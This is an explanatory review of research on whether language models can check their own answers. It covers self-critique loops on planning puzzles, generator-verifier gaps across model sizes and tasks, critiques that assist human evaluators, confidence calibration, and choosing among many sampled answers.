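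The Game of 24 result is more surprising because the verifier's verdicts looked useful. If five of 100 first answers are right, then at the rates in the table the verifier accepts four of those five and ten of the 95 wrong ones. That makes 29% of the accepted answers right, compared with 5% of all first answers, which is a big improvement for a filter that only has to respond when it accepts an answer.

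The loop has to answer every puzzle, so it sends back the other 86 answers, including the right one that the verifier rejected, and tells the model that they are wrong. A false rejection does more harm in such a loop than in filtering. The rejected answer often comes back with an incorrect suggestion for how to fix it, and its replacement will probably be wrong, since GPT-4 solves only one in 20 of these puzzles at the first attempt. The ten wrong answers that the verifier accepted are final. The loop can only improve on the first attempts by turning wrong answers into right ones, which it evidently did very rarely.

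*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) models such loops with separate terms for false acceptance, false rejection, repair and damage. In the worst sequence, the verifier rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the verifier accepts the broken version.

The test mixture also made GPT-4 look better at checking its own work than it was. It correctly judged only 71 of 100 of its own Game of 24 expressions. If about 5% of those expressions were right, it must have accepted at least a quarter of the wrong ones, and each such acceptance ends the loop with a wrong answer.

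The same problem appeared with a different checking prompt. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before each verdict raised the accuracy of its Game of 24 verdicts from 87% to 98.8% and the loop's score from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% it reached with a sound verifier and first-error feedback. In graph coloring, step-by-step checking accepted 40% of the right colorings in the mixture and 11% of the wrong ones, which would make a useful filter, but the loop scored 0%. Sixteen of the first answers were right, so at a 40% acceptance rate the checker would have accepted about six of them in the first round. The rates measured on the mixture therefore cannot have held for the answers in the loop, which is why a verifier needs to be tested on the answers it will have to judge.

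### Retrieval or checking

In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues from the same Arizona State University group attribute these failures to approximate retrieval. They argue that a language model assembles an answer from similar material in its training data instead of working it out, so the problem's complexity is irrelevant and there is no reason to expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one. A model would be good at criticism only if its training data contained corrections as well as correct answers. Their best evidence is Mystery Blocksworld, where changing the names without otherwise changing the problems cut GPT-4's accuracy from 40% to 4%.

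They recommend using models to generate ideas in a design they call LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, a set of outside critics tests it, and the problems they find go into the next prompt. If the critics are sound, the system never returns an invalid plan, but it finds a valid one only if the model proposes one. The model can also translate a plan into a format the critics can read, and help experts write down the rules the critics enforce. Someone has to build the critics, which takes a few lines of code for Game of 24 but can take a lot of work for a realistic problem.

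The group's own Blocksworld result, in which self-critique raised accuracy by 15 points, is some evidence against the retrieval explanation. Retrieval could still account for it, since Blocksworld is a well-known planning problem with plenty of text about it, and the gain disappeared when the names changed. But retrieval doesn't explain the Game of 24 result, where step-by-step prompting made GPT-4 almost perfect at judging 4,100 expressions, many of them random. That looks much more like doing the arithmetic than recalling similar text.

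*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Its main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model. To check a plan, the model had to look up each action's preconditions, determine whether they held, and write out the resulting state. If it judged the plan wrong, it planned again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, up to ten times. The "voting" column below shows the result when the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict was used.

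| Task | No critique | Self-critique | Self-critique with voting | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

The model's own verdicts helped almost as much as the true ones. On Blocksworld, self-critique also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%, but it did not help the smaller Gemma 2 27B.

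Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the checking prompt, using problems with three to seven blocks. The full prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Without the three numbered instructions and the definition of the rules, accuracy was 64.0%. It fell to 57.5%, almost no gain, when the prompt told the model to reason in steps but not to verify each action. The remaining errors were mostly false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on graph coloring. Rarely rejecting correct answers is much safer in a loop that rewrites whatever the verifier rejects.

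This experiment used some outside information, because the checking prompt for the results in the table contained eight worked examples whose verdicts the researchers had confirmed with a validation program. Removing such examples made almost no difference on the larger problems. More seriously, the researchers did not compare self-critique with a majority vote over an equal number of fresh plans, though GPT-4's result above suggests that voting adds little on Blocksworld.

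Theory doesn't rule out plan-checking by language models either. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) studies transformers, the neural networks behind these models, using a simple programming language for computations they can perform. For plans over a fixed set of objects, the paper shows how to build a program in this language that tracks every fact about the world and tests each action's preconditions. A transformer that checks such plans can therefore exist, but a given model may not have learned to do so.

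In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on the Countdown puzzle, which is much like Game of 24, and studied how it checked its own work. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, could switch off its self-verification. In this narrow case, checking depended on an identifiable mechanism that the model had learned.

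### Reasoning models as solvers

The Arizona State group had described earlier language models as approximate retrievers. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), the group instead calls OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, an approximate reasoner. The o1-preview version solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The smaller o1-mini solved 96% of a graph-coloring set on which GPT-4 had scored 16%.

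Later models did much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without a planning program, averaged about 97% on four problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in the standard benchmark.

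| Solver | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when random strings replaced every meaningful name. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, so familiarity may still have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems in total. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only retrieve plans.

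Language models still fail many planning tasks. On *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92% of a task's requirements on average, but it met all of them in only 63% of tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that four models, working as agents on problems of 2 to 30 actions, failed to reach the goal in most cases. Their most common error was ignoring an action's preconditions. They did not inspect the current state before acting, even when they could.

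### Reasoning models as checkers

There is much less evidence about checking. The studies above used programs to judge the final plans, so they measure the reasoning models as generators. A model that reasons at length can check its work before it answers, but a high score doesn't show how much checking contributed.

*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) examines how reasoning models fail at graph coloring. Heyman and Zylberberg used 500 graphs, each with eight points to be colored using four colors, and asked about each one five times in two different wordings. The most common error for nearly every model was to declare a colorable graph impossible. The models' reasoning and explanations included invented edges, the same mistake GPT-4 made as a checker. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared a graph impossible 39 times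 in the mathematical wording, and in 33 of those cases it would have been right if its invented edges had existed.

More reasoning made these errors much rarer. When set to high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini each made no errors in 2,500 attempts with the mathematical wording. Many of the written-out chains of thought contained an invented edge that did not lead to a wrong answer, in some cases because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it.

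o1-preview was poor at the related skill of recognizing when a problem has no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals, such as two blocks each on top of the other. It identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54.

Newer evidence also weakens the claim that complexity is irrelevant to checking. Lu and colleagues found that, relative to how well they solved each task, models verified sudoku and 3SAT, a form of the SAT problem, more accurately than tasks such as matrix multiplication, where checking offers no comparable shortcut. Verification also brought larger gains on these puzzles. But two sets of mathematics word problems showed the same pattern, which complexity theory does not explain. When models checked their own answers, their accuracy at solving a type of task had almost no correlation with their gain from checking it.

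A direct test would give a 2026 reasoning model the original mixture of right and wrong answers and count its false rejections. No such study seems to exist for these four tasks.

### What a sound verifier still adds

The advantage of an outside checker now appears on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview in a loop with sound verifiers for up to ten rounds, on problems much harder than the original ones. These included Blocksworld problems that needed plans of at least 20 steps, graphs with 20 points, and Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and can get them permanently stuck.

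| Task | o1-preview alone | With a sound verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld | 24% | 98% |
| Hard graph coloring | 64% | 94% |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% |

It is unclear how much of these gains came from the verdicts and how much from the extra attempts, because the experiment had no self-critique loop with the same number of rounds. But a sound verifier can establish which solutions are correct, which self-critique can't do however good the model is. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, and VAL established which ones.

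A checking program can test a reasoning model's answers while the model is still thinking. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that does this for Game of 24 expressions. Once the program has confirmed a correct expression, it inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning to make the model stop there, so that it doesn't go on to reject the correct answer.

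## Measuring the gap across model sizes and kinds of task

The puzzle experiments used a few models, and only tasks that a program can check, so they can't show whether checking improves as models grow, or how it differs between arithmetic, trivia and writing. Answering those questions requires taking the same measurement on many models and several kinds of task, as a team at OpenAI did in 2022. The team also asked whether a model can explain what is wrong with an answer it rates as poor.

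### Judging an answer and explaining the verdict

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained five models of varying capability on a summarization task. Each model read a passage and a question about it, such as where the story is set, and wrote a short answer. The same model also learned from human examples to estimate the probability that an answer has a flaw and to write a critique that names one. In one training example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

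The researchers put the three abilities on one scale by asking how good an answer each of them yields:

- Generation: the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination: the model writes two answers to the same question, and the one with the lower estimated probability of a flaw wins.
- Critique: the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how serious each critique is, and the answer with the milder critique wins.

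Discrimination minus generation is almost the same quantity as Song and colleagues' self-gap, except that it uses a choice between two answers instead of a score threshold. Both answers should be to the same question because a model can often tell that a question is hard, which helps to predict mistakes but not to choose between answers.

Both discrimination and critique beat generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. In summarization, discrimination also beat critique, by about the same margin at every model size. The models could apparently tell that some summaries were worse without naming a flaw that a person would accept as serious. The team also built synthetic tasks in which a program judged both the answers and the critiques. Discrimination beat critique on 3SAT but lost to it on addition and reading comprehension. Critique has an advantage in this comparison because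 a person or program checks it, so a model can guess at a flaw and the checker will throw out bad guesses.

The difference between discrimination and critique matters for human oversight. If a supervisor can't judge a long answer directly, a critique such as "the setting is a video game" gives them something specific to look up. With only a low score, they have to either trust the model or ignore it. If developers train a model on human approval, the training will fail to remove flaws that the model can detect but people can't see.

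Critiques did help people find flaws. When human labelers reviewed summaries that other people had written to be deliberately misleading, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's critiques. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticize in 54% of cases alone and 78% with help. The second result also casts doubt on the measurements, because human ratings were the standard of quality for summaries, and people evidently miss a lot. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a later collection of datasets, is meant to fix this by supplying solutions whose errors experts have marked, so that researchers can compare a model's critiques with the experts' annotations.

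A model may correctly judge that an answer is flawed without having found the flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that their discriminator may have recognized a labeler's writing style and guessed that this labeler's summaries tend to have flaws. A model may also reveal a flaw in a written critique even when it gives the wrong verdict as a discriminator. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained discriminators to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, models trained to write critiques caught the bug about 54% of the time. Any measured gap therefore depends on how the researchers ask for the verdict.

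### One measurement on many models

Song and colleagues varied the way of asking as well as the model. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions, because that later training differs between companies and can already include a round of self-improvement. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and then judged each of them once. The researchers asked for verdicts in three ways:

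- Multiple choice. The model labels the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" with no reasoning, and the probability it gives to "Correct" is the score.
- Reasoned score. The model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then a score from 1 to 10. (A variant asks for a yes-or-no verdict.)
- Tournament. The model compares two answers at a time, and the winners go on to the next round.

The table shows two of the families on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. The multiple-choice filter keeps roughly the top fifth of answers to each question, the reasoned-score filter keeps those that scored at least 8, and the tournament runs for five rounds. The gaps are in percentage points. The last column is the relative gap, the gain as a share of the room for improvement.

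| Model | Accuracy | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, tournament | Gap, reasoned score | Relative gap, reasoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 2.7 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 8.4% |
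| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Most of the gaps are positive, so these models could usually improve their arithmetic by judging their own answers, but the gains are modest. With reasoned scores, no model in the table gained more than three points. One reason may be that the models graded too generously. The most common score was 10 for every model whose scores the researchers plotted, and a filter that passes most answers can't change the average much.

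Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as examples. Their figures support this for reasoned scores, where all three had gaps of less than one point, but not for multiple choice, where Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.2. A more accurate conclusion is that very small models get nothing from writing a justification. Writing a useful one requires following instructions and reasoning about someone else's solution, and these models can do little of either.

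Multiple-choice verification produced some of the largest gains, but it also made the 14B and 32B Qwen-1.5 models worse, although both are better at arithmetic than the 7B model that gained most. A test of only this method on a single model size could therefore suggest that self-verification helps or that it hurts, depending on the size chosen.

The methods also give conflicting results on individual answers, which makes them worth combining. When the researchers kept only the answers that passed multiple choice, the reasoned score and the yes-or-no verdict, the gap for Qwen-2 72B rose to 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. Repeating one method probably adds less, at least for large models, because they nearly always gave the same verdict when they judged the same answer 64 times. Many of their errors are therefore unlikely to average out.

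### The trend with training compute

The researchers' main finding is that, with reasoned scores, the relative gap in the last column rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount to the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves by judging its own answers. The size of this increase differs between model families.

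The absolute gap shows no such trend, because larger models have fewer mistakes to remove. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 2.8 points and Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1, but the smaller model was wrong 51% of the time and the larger one 18%.

The relative gap is an average over questions, so eliminating a 1% error rate on an easy question counts as much as eliminating a 50% error rate on a harder one. More questions are easy for larger models, so this weighting could have created the trend artificially. Dividing the total gain by the total room for improvement is cruder but avoids this problem, and the trend remains. For the four Qwen-2 models, in order of size, the results are 0.9%, 5.4%, 8.4% and 11.4%.

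The trend is still loose. Some families contributed only two or three models, and the Qwen-1.5 7B model has a smaller relative gap than the 4B one. Instruction-trained models did not follow the trend reliably either. The relative gap rose steadily with size in the three Llama-2-Chat models, but not in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. Almost everyone uses instruction-trained models, so the trend is a better guide to what pre-training provides than to how well a finished product will check its own work.

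The researchers also tried different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with a larger verifier and shrank with a larger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot. In self-verification one model does both jobs, so the generator and verifier grow together. On arithmetic, the rising relative gap suggests that checking ability improved a little faster than mistakes became harder to catch. Saunders and colleagues had found something similar in summarization, where larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but were still better at criticizing their own.

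### Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues chose two more tasks to test the intuition that a gap appears where checking is easier than solving. If that is right, Sudoku should have a big gap and trivia should have none.

The sudoku test used 288 puzzles on a 4×4 grid, and the models reasoned in writing both to solve them and to check the solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
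| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | −0.9 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | −1.8 |

Qwen-2 72B almost tripled its accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters made clear gains, and not all of them did. Llama-3.1 70B quadrupled its accuracy, but Llama-3 70B got worse, and Llama-2 70B had no right answers left after filtering. This fits the researchers' guess that a model's training data matters as much as how easy the check is, though they did not examine that data.

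The 17-point gain on sudoku also looks less exceptional relative to the room for improvement. The same model gained only 2.1 points on GSM8K, but its relative gaps were closer, at 20.8% on sudoku and 14.3% on GSM8K. Most of the difference in points arises because the model got 91% of its sudoku attempts wrong, but only 18% of its GSM8K attempts.

For trivia, the researchers used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short factual answers. Qwen-2 72B answered only 41.5% correctly, which left plenty of room to improve, but filtering its answers changed its accuracy by less than half a point. No model in any family gained as much as one point, and some lost one or two. Song and colleagues had predicted this. A model needs the same learned fact to check a trivia answer as to produce it, because there is no calculation to redo.

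The trivia experiment used only multiple-choice verification, the least stable of the study's methods. A model that could write a few sentences before judging an answer might recall related facts that count against a wrong one. The result is therefore strong evidence that models gain nothing from judging their own trivia answers instantly, but weaker evidence that slower checking would fail too.

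### How a factual gap opens and closes

Davidson and colleagues found a generator-verifier gap on factual tasks, where Song and colleagues had found none. Davidson's team used the 150 invented facts mentioned in the first section, so they could control how often each fact appeared in training. They wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each fact, and the training text contained no questions.

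All eight models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them, and in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, recall never caught up. A weak association may be enough for recognition, which would explain this order. A model that has loosely linked a drug with a disease can confirm the link when given both names, but to recall the drug it has to produce an unusual word in full that doesn't appear in the question.

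Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then leveled off, at a higher point in the larger models. A model can therefore have a factual gap either because it has not seen a fact often enough or because it has partly forgotten it.

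Nobody outside the companies knows how often a given fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so the researchers used press coverage as a stand-in when they tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked about the closing value of the S&P 500, which gets heavy coverage, professional basketball scores, which get less, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. The dates ran from 2002 to 2024, and recent events generally have more written about them. The results fell into three stages. For the least-covered events, the models could neither recall nor recognize the answer. With more coverage they could recognize it but often not recall it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Lottery numbers did not reach the last stage in any year.

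Basketball games from around 2013 were in the middle stage. GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked for it. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when the researchers supplied it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking the model about each claim will lead it to accept only the right score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in about 2%. In the rest, it will accept both or neither.

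Some of the paper's other gaps are harder to interpret because they are accuracy at judging minus accuracy at answering. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, recalled 0% of the facts and judged 39% of the claims correctly. Its 39-point gap is the largest of any model, even though random guessing would have judged 50% of the claims correctly. The full-size GPT-5.4 recalled 45% and judged 73% correctly, so its smaller gap of 28 points reflects a real ability to recognize facts.

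More reasoning didn't improve recall, as one would expect if recalling a fact leaves nothing to work out. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left recall at 45%. The model accepted more correct claims (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%). In the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, rejection of wrong claims fell from 54% to 43%. Extra reasoning seems to have made these models more likely to accept claims without much improving their recall. The Gemini models did not show this pattern.

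### How both factual results can hold

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because Natural Questions covers well-known facts, which models can both recall and recognize. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-2 0.5B answered only 6.5% of those questions correctly and even the 72B model missed more than half. For these models, most of the facts were not in the last stage, where a model can do both. Many may have been in the first stage, where a model can neither recall nor recognize a fact, which would also produce no gap.

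A more important difference is where the candidate answers came from. Davidson and colleagues gave the model the right answer and asked it whether that answer was right. Song and colleagues had the model choose among answers it had written itself. If a model can recognize a fact but never produces it, the first test will show a large gap because the researchers supply information from outside the model. The second will show none because the model has no right answer to select.

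The wrong answers differ as well. In the basketball test, the researchers made them by changing the real score by up to ten points. A model already rates the wrong answers it writes as plausible, so they may be much harder for it to reject. Suppose GPT-5.4 wrote the right score half the time. If it judged its own answers as well as it judged the researchers', the filtering formula from the first section gives an increase in accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it accepted its own wrong scores as often as its right ones, filtering would not improve its accuracy. Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering, so it is unclear which case is closer to what would happen.

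One of their experiments does show that plausible wrong answers are harder to reject. They asked models whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, the American weekly pop chart, in a certain week. The models were more likely to reject a random song from that week's top ten than a song that had held the position one week earlier or later. The models seem to have linked the song with the position, but not firmly with the date. Such an association is enough to reject a random song, but not to reject the mistakes it would cause.

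The studies also differ in their models and methods. Song and colleagues used base models from 2024 or earlier that judged answers immediately, whereas Davidson and colleagues used instruction-trained models that reasoned before judging. Nobody seems to have filtered a 2026 model's factual answers with its own reasoned verdicts. Doing so would show how much each difference matters.

### When producing outruns judging

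*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argues that models often compare better with people at producing responses than at judging them. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and people rated whether it was correct. In the other, the model had to pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at picking the correct one.

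Models also had trouble answering questions about text they had just written. In one story GPT-4 wrote, three friends building a house spent years sketching designs. When asked about the story, GPT-4 answered that they had sketched only one design.

When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the other options were off topic and 19% if they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases. A benchmark with easy wrong options can therefore make a poor verifier look perfect. A model that verifies its own work will face many subtle errors, because its mistakes tend to be fluent and on topic.

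The paradox is consistent with the positive gaps that Song and colleagues measured. As West and colleagues define it, a model shows the paradox when it judges worse than we would expect of a person who writes as well as it does. A model can fall well short of that standard and still judge well enough to improve its average answer. In the image tests, for example, the models that judged pictures were more accurate than the models that produced them, but West and colleagues still count this as support for the paradox because people judged better.

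Some of the apparent advantage in generation also comes from the two versions of the task not being equally hard. A dialogue has many acceptable next lines, and a model can write any of them. The multiple-choice version has only one correct option, and the others may be deliberately misleading.

West and colleagues suggest that the training objective partly explains the gap, because base models learn to reproduce expert text and learn to understand it only as far as that helps them reproduce it. This is plausible for judging style and content, but it fits less well with the results on invented facts, which models learned from plain sentences and could recognize before they could produce. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the task, with models better at producing than judging when the work is long and open-ended and its flaws are subtle, and better at judging when the answer is a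 short fact and the alternative is clearly different.

Recent models still miss subtle flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can pick the sounder of two designs for a machine-learning experiment when one contains a planted flaw. Frontier models missed the flaw in many pairs, and their choices changed with the order of the two designs. They also favored designs that were specific and conventional, even when the specific or conventional detail was the flaw. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the same models put such flaws into their own designs, so it can't show whether they are better at designing experiments or at judging them.

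### Confidence that follows consistency

If models judge their own answers poorly, developers could train them to do it better. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried a simple version of this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* and examined what the models had learned. They trained each of ten small open models to predict its chance of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

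Training seemed to work. When the untrained models stated their confidence as a number, it had almost no correlation with their real accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The researchers read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity instead of asking for a number, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method.)

The researchers then compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are on a few options, regardless of which are right:

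consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. Suppose a model gives 90% to one of four options and splits the rest evenly. Its consistency is 0.69 whether or not that option is right, but its accuracy is 90% if the option is right and about 3% if it is wrong.

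On unfamiliar topics, the trained models' confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted that it would do worse than guessing, although it reliably picked the same wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency more closely.

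Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. The first is a signal of how settled the model's answer is, which works on any topic. The second is learned from experience and tracks which kinds of question the model answers well or badly, but it doesn't carry over to new subjects. The first signal may be the same for a firmly settled false answer as for a true one.

These predictions could not produce a self-gap in Song and colleagues' sense. The model makes them before it answers, so every answer to a question gets the same score and a filter cannot choose between them. They are useful for deciding when to decline a question or call in a person. A verifier that scores finished answers could have the same weakness if its scores mostly reflect how readily the model would give each answer. It would then favor the model's most common answer, much as a majority vote does, and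 would fail on the same questions. Yax and colleagues did not test whether verifiers do this, since they used only small models that answered without reasoning.

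## Choosing the right answer among many samples

To beat a majority vote, a verifier has to recognize right answers that the model rarely produces. Contest mathematics is a good place to test this. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a researcher can use the answer key, which the model never sees, to count how often the right answer appears among the model's samples and how often the model picks it.

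### Coverage outruns selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how much a model can gain from repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the bugs with one sample and produced at least one working fix for 56% with 250 samples. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. Where a program could test the answers, higher coverage directly improved performance. Where no program could, choosing answers by majority vote or with reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving after several hundred samples.

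*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting converges to a limit as samples are added, and that this limit depends only on how likely the model is to give each answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Ten samples will include a right answer 89% of the time, but adding samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Weighting each vote by a reward model's score raises the limit, as long as the scores are better than random.

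This potential gain remains in better models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that making five attempts instead of one on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for agents, raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

### The Self-Verification Cliff

In Jain's results (given as percentages in the first section), GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight samples for 47 of the 86 problems and picked a right one for 36. A single sample would have been right on about 30, so choosing among the samples gained about six problems out of a possible 17, or 36% of the possible gain. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible gain. Majority voting also fell short of the full possible gain.

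The model that was better at solving problems had the larger shortfall. Jain concludes that the "cliff" between producing a correct answer and selecting it widens as models become more capable, and calls it a structural ceiling on self-improvement.

Results from 86 problems and two models are limited evidence for that conclusion. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference between recovering 36% and 43% of the headroom is about one problem. The two models come from different companies and differ in far more than ability, so comparing them can't establish a trend. Both are the small, cheap versions in their product lines. The shortfall is well supported, since GPT-5.4-mini failed to choose an available correct answer on 11 problems, but its size could easily differ on another set of problems.

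### How the gap and the shortfall can both grow

Song and colleagues found that the relative self-gap grows with training compute, which seems to conflict with a shortfall that widens with ability. But the two measures describe different parts of the headroom, and more capable models can have more headroom to divide. These two invented models show how it works:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
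|---|---|---|
| One sample | 20% | 40% |
| Coverage | 30% | 65% |
| Chosen answer | 24% | 50% |
| Gap | 4 points | 10 points |
| Relative gap (gain as a share of all errors) | 5% | 17% |
| Selection shortfall | 6 points | 15 points |
| Headroom recovered | 40% | 40% |

The stronger model has a larger relative gap, as in Song and colleagues' results, and a larger shortfall, as in Jain's. But both models recover the same share of their headroom, so by that measure the two are equally good at choosing the right answer.

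The widening that Jain reports can hold only for problems that are still hard for the model, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve.

### Two hundred answers and fifty checks of each

The strongest evidence that a model can choose well among its own answers comes from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro and spent far more on checking than Jain's eight samples would suggest is normal. Their procedure had three stages:

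1. The model wrote 200 answers to each question.
2. It checked each answer 50 times. In each check it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors, and gave a verdict of right or wrong. The average verdict was the answer's score.
3. If the top answers disagreed but scored within five percentage points of one another, the model compared them in pairs. It looked for the place where two solutions diverged and decided which was correct there. It repeated each comparison 100 times, and the answer that won the most pairings was the final choice.

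The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the LiveBench sets contain newer mathematics problems and logic puzzles.

| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-checks only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
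| Self-checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Right answer among the 200 | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

The full procedure beat the vote on all four sets and slightly outscored the reasoning model o1-preview. By Jain's measure, it recovered 70%, 59%, 52% and 46% of the headroom, from left to right, while the vote recovered 30%, 49%, 23% and 16%. A vote over 1,000 answers was no better than one over 200, so the extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

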